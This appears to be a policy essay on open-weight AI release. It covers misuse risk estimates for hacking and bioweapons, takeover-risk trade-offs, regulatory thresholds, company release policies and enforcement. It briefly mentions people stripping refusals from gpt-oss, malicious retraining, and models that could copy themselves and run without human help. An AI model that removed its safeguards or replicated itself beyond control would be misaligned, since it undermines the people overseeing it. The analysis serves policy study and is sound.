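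The team first tried leading closed models, which CBS News says included Claude Opus and Fable. The work involved submitting real attack commands, which the companies' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face credits open models, particularly GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of the intruder's encrypted code.

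The think tank CEPA wrote that GLM-5.2 "succeeded in defusing the danger" and argued against rules that would delay models needed for defence. Hugging Face, in its disclosure, credited the model only with the analysis. CEPA's worry about delay has some basis, because Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 only about four weeks before the investigation. Another month of testing would have left Hugging Face with an older open model, which might or might not have been good enough.

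The case is weaker evidence for releasing models with stronger hacking skills. GLM-5.2, the model that helped Hugging Face, built no full exploits in the British and American institutes' tests, so it would still have been public if developers had withheld every model at the level of Mythos. Reading an attack log is also a different task from building an attack. Defenders who want to find flaws in their own software before criminals do have more reason to want the strongest model available.

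Closed models could also help defenders more than they did that week. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives approved security teams more help with hacking tasks. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, but it would have had to send its log to another company. That company, OpenAI, was also the source of the attack, though neither company knew this at first.

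David Sacks concluded from the incident that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, writing that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. This advice suits Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, but the risk of being locked out in an emergency is real. Smaller companies may find the advice hard to follow. One reader commented on the disclosure to ask whether a model with 27 billion weights would be enough for a firm without Hugging Face's hardware, and the incident doesn't show whether it would.

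### Why biology may favour attackers

In computer security, attackers and defenders can often use the same discovery, and a fix can reach millions of machines at almost no cost. In biology, knowing how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't protect people in the same way, because someone still has to develop a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it. A better model can speed up only part of that work.

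In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, Amodei argued that wide access may not favour defenders, because capable models might help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials.

Some defences don't require knowing the virus in advance. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could stop an attacker before they make the virus.

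In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong general forecasters about the likely effect of such measures. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if governments also required frontier models to be closed, companies protected those models against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

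The institute's summary gives only the combined effect of these measures. If screening accounts for most of the drop from 1.25% to 0.4%, open release adds less risk than that drop suggests. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could eliminate most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from later models that help develop new weapons.

The survey also shows that specialists can badly underestimate the pace of AI. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The median specialist had estimated that reaching this level would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. But in the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory, so a high test score may not increase the risk that much.

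### 100,000 deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year, on average, than if nobody released such models and closed ones had strong safeguards.

The average comes mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% would add an average of only 30,000 deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 from Covid-sized pandemics alone would take an increase of about 0.33%. Deadlier pandemics or other attacks could supply the difference. Greenblatt mentions that a few very large pandemics account for much of the expected harm, and that one attack might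 inspire others, but he doesn't show how he reached the total.

A commenter on the essay compared the figure with deaths from past epidemics, which killed an average of about 0.03% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. That share is equivalent to 2.36 million people in 2025, so another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of about 4%.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models part of the same risk in more detail, covering epidemics started by one person or a very small group. Righetti supposes that AI lets another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. About 981,000 people could then engineer a virus, up from 89,000, though he assumes that fewer than one in a million of them would try in any year. The table shows his results beside the other estimates.

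| Estimate | Attacks covered | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Misuse of open models that significantly help amateurs | Up by somewhat more than 0.1 points | Up by about 100,000 |
| Righetti | Lone attackers and very small groups | From 0.15% to 1.0% | From 2,000 to 14,000 |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | From 0.1% to 0.6% | From 2,000 to 8,000 |
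| Forecasting Research Institute | Any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | From 0.3% to 1.25% | Not given |

Righetti's death toll of 14,000 a year is the median of his simulated results, 90% of which lie between 1,200 and 305,000. The average is higher because the worst results pull it up. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for lopsided quantities like this, they average nearly 60,000 deaths a year, about 50,000 more than without the AI. That increase is half of Greenblatt's figure, even though Righetti's model leaves out larger groups and states. Both estimates depend heavily on guesses about how many people would try.

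Nobody knows whether any open model has reached the level Greenblatt describes. In 2025 he estimated perhaps a 35% chance that o3 had reached it, if someone brought out its full abilities. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, after retraining for biology, did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests.

### Why Greenblatt still doesn't oppose release

Greenblatt puts the expected harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million. For the everyday benefits to match that harm, open release would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models closed. He doubts that it would. If nothing else mattered, he would consider such releases harmful on balance.

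But he thinks they also reduce the risk of AI takeover, because safety researchers outside the companies could study and retrain the models, and the public would get a clearer idea of what AI can do. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%. Averaged across possible outcomes, he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, through takeover and other causes.

With 8.2 billion people alive, 20% is about 1.6 billion deaths. If takeover accounts for nearly all of them, each percentage point of takeover risk corresponds to about 55 million expected deaths. If a year of open release caused 100,000 deaths, it would then have to lower the chance of takeover by about 0.002 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths.

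No study could detect a change that small. Greenblatt's conclusion hardly depends on the figure of 100,000, because even if the true number were a million, open release would need to cut the risk by only 0.02 points. His conclusion does depend on whether open weights reduce takeover risk at all. If they raise it by 0.002 points, the expected death toll doubles.

Open releases could raise the risk of loss of control by helping outside researchers make AI more capable in general, as Greenblatt acknowledges. He thinks the good effects probably outweigh this, but says he hasn't fully justified that view. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk, but that doesn't mean open release reduces it.

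The less likely someone thinks takeover is, the larger the share of that risk open release must remove to make up for a given number of deaths. Suppose someone puts the chance of takeover at 0.1% and agrees with Greenblatt about how deadly it would be. Open release would have to remove almost 2% of that risk to make up for 100,000 deaths, compared with only 0.006% on Greenblatt's figures.

His conclusion also assumes that companies and governments will handle advanced AI badly. He says that if he expected them to manage it well, the deaths probably wouldn't be worth accepting. Despite his conclusion, he won't campaign for release. He would regard publishing such a model as "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He expects developers to remove virology data from training, which he guesses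 might cut the risk to a half or a third.

More capable models would change his mind. He thinks open release will probably be bad once models can either significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. He expects much higher risk from models that significantly speed up research into biological weapons and leans against releasing them, but is less certain. He also opposes releasing a model of any ability if doing so gives away major training advances that other leading developers don't yet have. He might favour releasing even very capable models, though, if researchers had largely solved the problem of making AI act as its developers intend.

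### If somebody else will publish anyway

Greenblatt compares a world with these open models to a world without them, but a single developer can rarely choose between the two. Transformer reports that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Lawfare notes that DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within months, and warns that abilities useful for biological weapons could spread in the same way. A developer may therefore reasonably doubt that holding back its own model achieves much.

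A rival's plan to release an equally dangerous model reduces both the harm and the benefit of releasing first, but does not change which is larger. Suppose a developer's model would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, and the rival will publish its own in four months. If the danger would end on the same date either way, waiting prevents about 33,000 expected deaths, while users lose four months of benefits. Both the harm and the benefit are a third of their full-year totals, so if release does more harm than good over a year, it also does more harm than good over four months.

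The answer could change if holding back a model does lasting harm. The developer may lose customers who never return, and a rival's model may become the one everybody builds on. The Cato Institute makes a similar argument about the country, saying that a policy preventing competitive American open models would damage its AI industry. Such harm could easily outweigh the danger from a model that adds almost no risk, but it would have to be enormous to outweigh 33,000 deaths.

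Rivals don't always release their models. Suppose five other developers could release an equal model within a year, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them does is then 33%, in which case the first developer's decision not to release keeps the ability from the public for at least a year. If each rival has a 50% chance of releasing, the chance that none does falls to 3%.

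Countries have a similar problem, because an American ban on publishing weights would leave Z.AI and Moonshot free to publish theirs. Banning American companies from using Chinese open models could be worse for security. An American company in Hugging Face's position would have lost its best fallback, while criminals would still have had access to the models.

### What a delay buys

Toner thinks governments can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but can't prevent it indefinitely. The first developer to reach the ability may need a world-class computing cluster. After that, the cost of matching it falls quickly, and she says the same ability can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

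She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch large stocks and enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Keeping a fixed level of AI ability away from every terrorist would likewise require controls that became more intrusive and less effective over time.

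Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They urged governments to put more effort into reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* reaches a similar conclusion about weapons of mass destruction, because nobody can monitor a strong model that runs on local hardware.

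Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between when people can clearly see a dangerous ability coming and when it becomes widely available. Developers can extend it by keeping new models private for a while, and better forecasts extend it by letting defenders start sooner. For hacking, she suggests using the time to train the people who run power grids and other critical systems, build the newest models into common security software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. A few months is enough for some of this work. In biology, it may be enough to stockpile masks or tighten DNA screening, but not to develop a new vaccine.

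If a dangerous open model would appear in 12 months and a defence that removes the danger would be ready in 18, delaying the model by four months would cut the dangerous period from six months to two. If the defence would take five years, the same delay would cut the period only from 48 months to 44. At Greenblatt's rate, the delay would save about 33,000 lives in either case, but in the second case most of the harm would still occur.

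Delaying a release by four months protects nobody if defenders start work only once the model is released, because the dangerous period is then just as long and starts four months later. Developers who withhold a model to give defenders time therefore need to tell them what to prepare for.

Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail if AI progresses so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would protect against an AI takeover because, she writes, societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

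## How do laws and company policies decide when to act?

A government or company that wants to give defenders time needs a trigger, meaning an event or measurement that changes what a developer may publish. It could wait until a model has done harm, but copies of that model would stay in circulation. It could test what each model can do, though tests may miss abilities that later training would bring out. Or it could use a proxy such as training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can know that number before the model is ready to test, but it is only a rough guide to danger.

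The table shows the triggers in five laws and proposals.

| Policy | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Training that costs over $100 million | The developer needs a safety plan and a way to shut the model down |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Training that takes more than 10^25 operations | The developer must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, even if the weights are open |
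| White House testing programme (2026) | State-of-the-art hacking ability in a closed American model | The company may let the government test it before release |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (2026 bill) | A model comes from a foreign adversary | The Commerce Department publishes comparisons and warnings |
| China's draft export controls (2026) | A technology uses AI to write malware or find software flaws | China bans or restricts its export |

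### NTIA's advice to monitor first

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to leave open weights alone for now and prepare to act later.

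NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on the result. To collect evidence, the government would audit closed models as well as open ones, because what closed models can do now is a good guide to what open ones will be able to do later. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.

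To evaluate the evidence, the government would compare the indicators with the thresholds and measure the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the lag between closed and open models. If the added risks of open weights substantially outweighed the added benefits, the government could restrict the weights or intervene elsewhere, for example by controlling laboratory materials.

In an appendix, NTIA illustrates how this might work for weapons, leaving the real thresholds to experts. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easy the materials are to buy. The suggested responses always include restricting open weights if an ordinary adult could make the weapon, but never if it would take a specialised doctorate. When an ordinary adult could make it and the materials are already heavily regulated, restricting open weights is the only option,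 since there is little room to tighten controls on the materials.

The plan depends on having enough time to act before open models reach a dangerous level. NTIA noted that restrictions work best before an open model has a given ability, but conceded that the evidence for them might appear only after somebody had built or released such a model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. If a restriction takes six months to bring into force, officials would have to start work two months before a closed model reached the dangerous level to be ready when open models caught up. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, closed models would be at about three-quarters of that level when the work had to start. The government would therefore need a lower threshold for starting work on a restriction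 than for restricting a release.

NTIA also said the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but CAISI has since done some of the monitoring by testing Chinese open models and estimating how far they lag. It is unclear what test result, if any, would lead the government to restrict one of these models.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

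California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, its main requirements applied to developers that spent $100 million on a model. The bill also had a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Its supporters intended it to cover models larger than those already released. The largest version of Llama 2, for example, cost an estimated $3.4 million at most to train, about a thirtieth of the $100 million threshold.

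*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that the vetoed bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off any model they "directly control". Developers don't control the copies that other people have downloaded, so the shutdown rule would have done little about open weights after release. The safety plan could have mattered more, because developers would have had to explain beforehand how they would prevent a catastrophe without being able to turn off those copies.

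Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He therefore accepted the basic idea of the trend-based argument but objected to how the bill measured the trend.

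He didn't explain what a trajectory analysis should contain. A reasonable start would be NTIA's indicators, which are repeated tests of the same abilities and an estimate of when open models will catch up. In 2024 there was little such evidence in public. By late 2026 there was a good deal on hacking but much less on biology, where the only randomised laboratory trial discussed here used models from mid-2025.

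Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be at least as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that the bill could give the public false confidence. Later evidence supports him. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index with about one-eleventh of the estimated training compute.

He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. That objection doesn't work well for open models, because their developers can't know where people will use them. A rule based on the setting would therefore have to apply to the hospital or bank that runs the model, and it wouldn't reach a criminal who runs it at home.

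Newsom was willing to act on harm that had already appeared, and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied in a press release from California State Senate District 11 that the risks of AI grow as the systems advance, and that California should pass safeguards before a catastrophe. Newsom agreed, but the two disagreed about whether the size of a training run was good enough evidence for deciding which developers to regulate.

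### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act also uses training compute, but it lets officials correct some mistakes. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can put a model trained with less compute in the same category if it has comparable abilities.

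The systemic-risk category matters for open models because the Act otherwise treats them leniently. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and customers. It still has to respect copyright rules and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is in the systemic-risk category, the developer loses this exemption and must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

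None of these duties bans open release, but it is hard to say what counts as reducing a risk when the developer can't monitor users or update their copies. The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code acknowledges that open models are difficult to monitor after release and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the models.

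Some of the best open models may fall just below the compute threshold. Epoch roughly estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10^24 operations and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with a little over 9 × 10^24. Neither would automatically count as posing systemic risk, although AISI found V4-Pro about as good at short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The Commission would have to notice such a model and designate it.

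Compute thresholds lose accuracy as training methods improve. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, even though it was far too small to meet the official American definition of a powerful dual-use model. NTIA also mentioned biological design tools with only hundreds of millions of weights. It suggested using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, then judging those models by their training data, tested abilities and number of users. That seems the best use for compute, because a regulator can check the figure early and with little effort, and a mistake then leads to an unnecessary test, which is much less serious for a developer than an unnecessary ban.

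### American measures in 2026

The White House programme for testing powerful models before release uses measured ability to decide which models to test. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American media, reports that companies are to submit closed American models that show "state-of-the-art" hacking ability on benchmarks. Submission is voluntary. Xinhua says that American open-weight models are exempt, and The Straits Times says that Chinese ones are too. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework.

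Officials sped up the programme after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, but because of the exemption, it didn't cover GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Even without the exemption, GLM-5.3 might not have counted as state of the art, because closed models had advanced by then.

Xinhua adds that open models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply. The government can download and test an open model once it is public, but by then a test can't stop the release. The government therefore loses more by exempting open models from early testing than it would by exempting closed ones.

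Congress has also considered a bill to promote open models, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. It was introduced on 27 August 2026 and would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*. A House committee approved it within days. The office of Rep. Gabe Evans, the bill's sponsor, says the department would publicly compare American open models with those of foreign adversaries on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. The department would also have to issue regular notices about the risks of using the foreign models, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and strongly opposes the bill.

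According to these accounts, the bill sorts models by country. A warning about a Chinese model might help a company worried about insecure code or censorship, but a criminal would have no reason to heed it. An American model that was just as good at hacking would qualify for support unless another rule excluded it.

Other American proposals would do more to restrict dangerous models. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that Senator Mark Warner called in July for mandatory safety testing of cutting-edge models, and that Amodei did the same soon afterwards. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand safety incident reporting and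 add audits of AI systems that help build new ones. A group of business leaders has also proposed letting the government halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

That authority would be useful against a closed model at any time, but against an open model only before the weights were published. The law would therefore need to define a risky model by its test results and require those results before release. Incident reports are a poor substitute, since the developer of an open model may never hear about an incident.

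### China's draft export controls

Most of the leading open models come from China, so Chinese law matters more here than American law. The Chinese government has generally encouraged open release. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China. *Beyond the Binary* notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

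In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. The Indian Express reports that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or continually change malware, and would restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The government cited the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. The draft was still open for public comment that month.

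The reported terms leave it unclear whether the controls would apply to published weights. A company that sells a foreign customer a program for finding flaws is plainly exporting a tool. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 can also find flaws, but it is a general-purpose model that Z.AI released for anyone to download. The controls would cover such a release only if officials treated a general-purpose model as a hacking tool and a public download as an export.

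If they did both, a developer might need permission before publishing any model with strong hacking skills, and China would have something close to a capability threshold. If they did neither, the controls would affect security companies but not models like GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The definitions of "tool" and "export" in the final text, or how officials treat the next major model, would help show whether China will restrict open release.

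### What companies promise

Meta, OpenAI and Moonshot have each stated conditions for publishing weights. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, describes attacks that could lead to catastrophe and bases Meta's decisions on how much a model would help someone carry them out. If the model would help significantly, Meta won't release it. If it would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta will stop developing it.

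Outsiders have had little chance to check how Meta applies this rule. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released the Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment under its framework, though the framework didn't commit it to publishing one. The models may well have passed, since nobody has shown that they were dangerous. But a rival, regulator or customer could not tell whether Meta had followed its own rule.

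OpenAI published more about gpt-oss, whose release it delayed in July 2025 for further tests. It compared maliciously retrained versions of the model with other models and with the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities. Transformer reports that OpenAI released the model after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and criticises this standard as "a moving target" with no outside oversight. OpenAI expected people to remove the model's refusals, and hundreds of versions without them have appeared.

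When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. The aim covers one kind of risk, and Moonshot didn't name a score or a test that would stop a release.

| Company | Condition for publishing | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (2025) | No significant uplift towards a catastrophic attack | The harm, and the tools people already have |
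| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Below a set level of danger, and not substantially worse than existing models | A fixed level and other models |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Doesn't extend the frontier of hacking ability | Other models |

### Limits that move and limits that don't

Moonshot's condition is relative, despite the word "absolute". It sets the limit for a new model according to what other models can do, so the limit rises whenever somebody builds a more capable one.

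Suppose the best closed models can complete hacking tasks that would take a person 10 hours, this length doubles every 4.7 months, and open models stay 5.5 months behind. One open developer promises never to publish a model better at hacking than the best closed one, and another promises never to publish a model that can complete a 40-hour task. The table shows what each would do with a model equal to the best open ones.

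| Months from now | Best closed model | Best open model | Relative rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 4 hours | Publish | Publish |
| 12 | 59 hours | 26 hours | Publish | Publish |
| 18 | 142 hours | 63 hours | Publish | Withhold |
| 24 | 344 hours | 153 hours | Publish | Withhold |

The absolute rule starts blocking releases after about 15 months, while the relative rule never blocks one, even though after two years open models can handle tasks 34 times as long as today's models can. A developer that is always behind the frontier can therefore keep a promise based on the relative rule without ever withholding a release.

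The rule's effect also depends on which models Moonshot compares its own with. If it means the best open model, and every other open developer makes the same promise and keeps it, nobody can publish a model better at hacking than those already available, so the relative rule would work like an absolute one. A single company that ignored the rule would raise the limit for everybody else. If Moonshot means the best model of any kind, open models can keep improving even when every open developer obeys the rule, because closed developers keep raising the limit.

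Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with either reading. Removing security data lowered its score on Moonshot's own test from just above that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, to just below it. The promise may therefore have affected what Moonshot released, but it still allowed the release of a model far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

A good argument for relative rules is that if people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects almost nobody and deprives users of its other benefits. But this argument only supports comparing a model with other open models. A closed model's safeguards can make it less useful to criminals, so an open model that only matches its capabilities could still add a lot of risk.

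Absolute thresholds can also outlast their purpose, because a level that is dangerous today may be tolerable once hospitals patch their software faster or DNA suppliers screen every order. Tests also become useless when models score close to 100% on them. Tse and colleagues let their threshold depend on how well society can defend itself, and recommend judging this as a whole instead of setting a separate test for each factor. That is sensible advice for a careful developer, but it would be hard to enforce because a careless one could claim that society is resilient enough.

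A better rule might fix the level of ability and let developers publish models above it only when a named defence is in place. For example, a developer could publish a model that helps people make viruses only after governments require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The limit could then rise only when defences improved, not merely because another company had trained a stronger model.

### Release in tiers

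Several proposals would replace the choice between open and closed release with tiers of access. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that most models could still be open to everyone. Models above a safety threshold would go only to approved researchers, much as the UK Biobank lets vetted scientists use medical data. Other people could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

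Giving weights to approved researchers creates a risk of leaks that grows with the number of laboratories holding a copy. Suppose 200 laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks them that year is 87%. With 20 laboratories, it is 18%. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within a week, which suggests that 1% may be optimistic for a large group. The comparison with medical data also has limits, because a stolen medical record exposes the people it describes, while a single leaked copy of a model can supply everyone who wants it.

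Sandboxes avoid this because the weights stay on the developer's computers. They suit a researcher who wants to retrain a model and see whether its safeguards survive, but not a clinic that needs to keep patient records on its own premises. The developer also still decides who gets access. A sandbox tier is therefore close to a closed model with better access for scientists. That may be right for the few most dangerous models, but it gives up much of what people value in open ones.

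Staged release can also do no more than delay publication of the weights. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI went through all the stages and published the weights within two weeks of announcing the model. The early stages protect the public only if a bad result can stop the weights from being published. If someone discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone of the scheme by Tse and colleagues, the only remaining option is to strengthen defences elsewhere.

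The Manhattan Institute proposes that American companies publish tested open models on a schedule in return for relief from competition law. It wants these models to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and it thinks a narrow range of capability meets both conditions. That range would shrink if Chinese open models kept improving while the safety limit stayed the same. Once the Chinese models passed the limit, American companies could not beat them without exceeding it too.

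### Who could enforce a threshold?

*Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another openly releases a similar one. In May 2025 Anthropic kept Opus 4 closed and warned that it might help people make weapons. The same month, DeepSeek released an updated R1 with open weights, and it beat Opus 4 on a combined set of benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured general ability, so R1 may not have been as useful for weapons, but the comparison shows why people would want both companies to use the same test.

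An American law could bind American developers, though NTIA notes that some commenters think the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. The government could also order sites such as Hugging Face to remove a model. A determined developer can get around such an order by using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single site controls and that the French company Mistral used to publish a model in 2023. NTIA concluded that the effectiveness of restrictions would depend in significant part on other countries adopting similar ones.

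The EU can fine foreign companies that offer models in Europe and can order them to withdraw a model from the European market. This gives a Chinese developer with European customers some reason to comply, but a company that earns nothing in Europe has less. Neither measure removes copies that people have already downloaded.

The United States has other ways to pressure Chinese developers, but they aren't tied to how dangerous a model is. Shepard and Eastland report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that copy American models by distillation, and that Beijing threatened to retaliate. In November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, according to Lau and colleagues. Chip controls take effect earlier than any release rule because they can prevent a model from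 being trained, but they hold back a model for translating medical notes as much as one that is good at hacking.

The Chinese government is in the best position to enforce a threshold on Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Its draft export controls suggest that it sees some AI hacking tools as a security risk, and it has its own infrastructure to protect. It may still hesitate to restrict companies whose open models have gained users around the world, particularly if American companies could publish stronger ones.

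An agreement between governments would need shared tests. British and American institutes already test models together, as they did with Kimi K3, and *Beyond the Binary* suggests building on the international network of such institutes. It also points to the treaty body for chemical weapons, whose scientific board regularly reviews new technology. Political support for anything similar in AI has been weak. The United States and Britain didn't sign the declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025, which had 64 signatories. The declaration endorsed open-source AI for the public and didn't address the special risks of the most advanced models.

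Open weights make it easier to catch a company that breaks an agreement. Any government can download the model, retrain it as an attacker would and measure what it can do, whereas it would need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model as thoroughly. But it would usually discover the breach only after the weights were published, when a penalty could only discourage future breaches.
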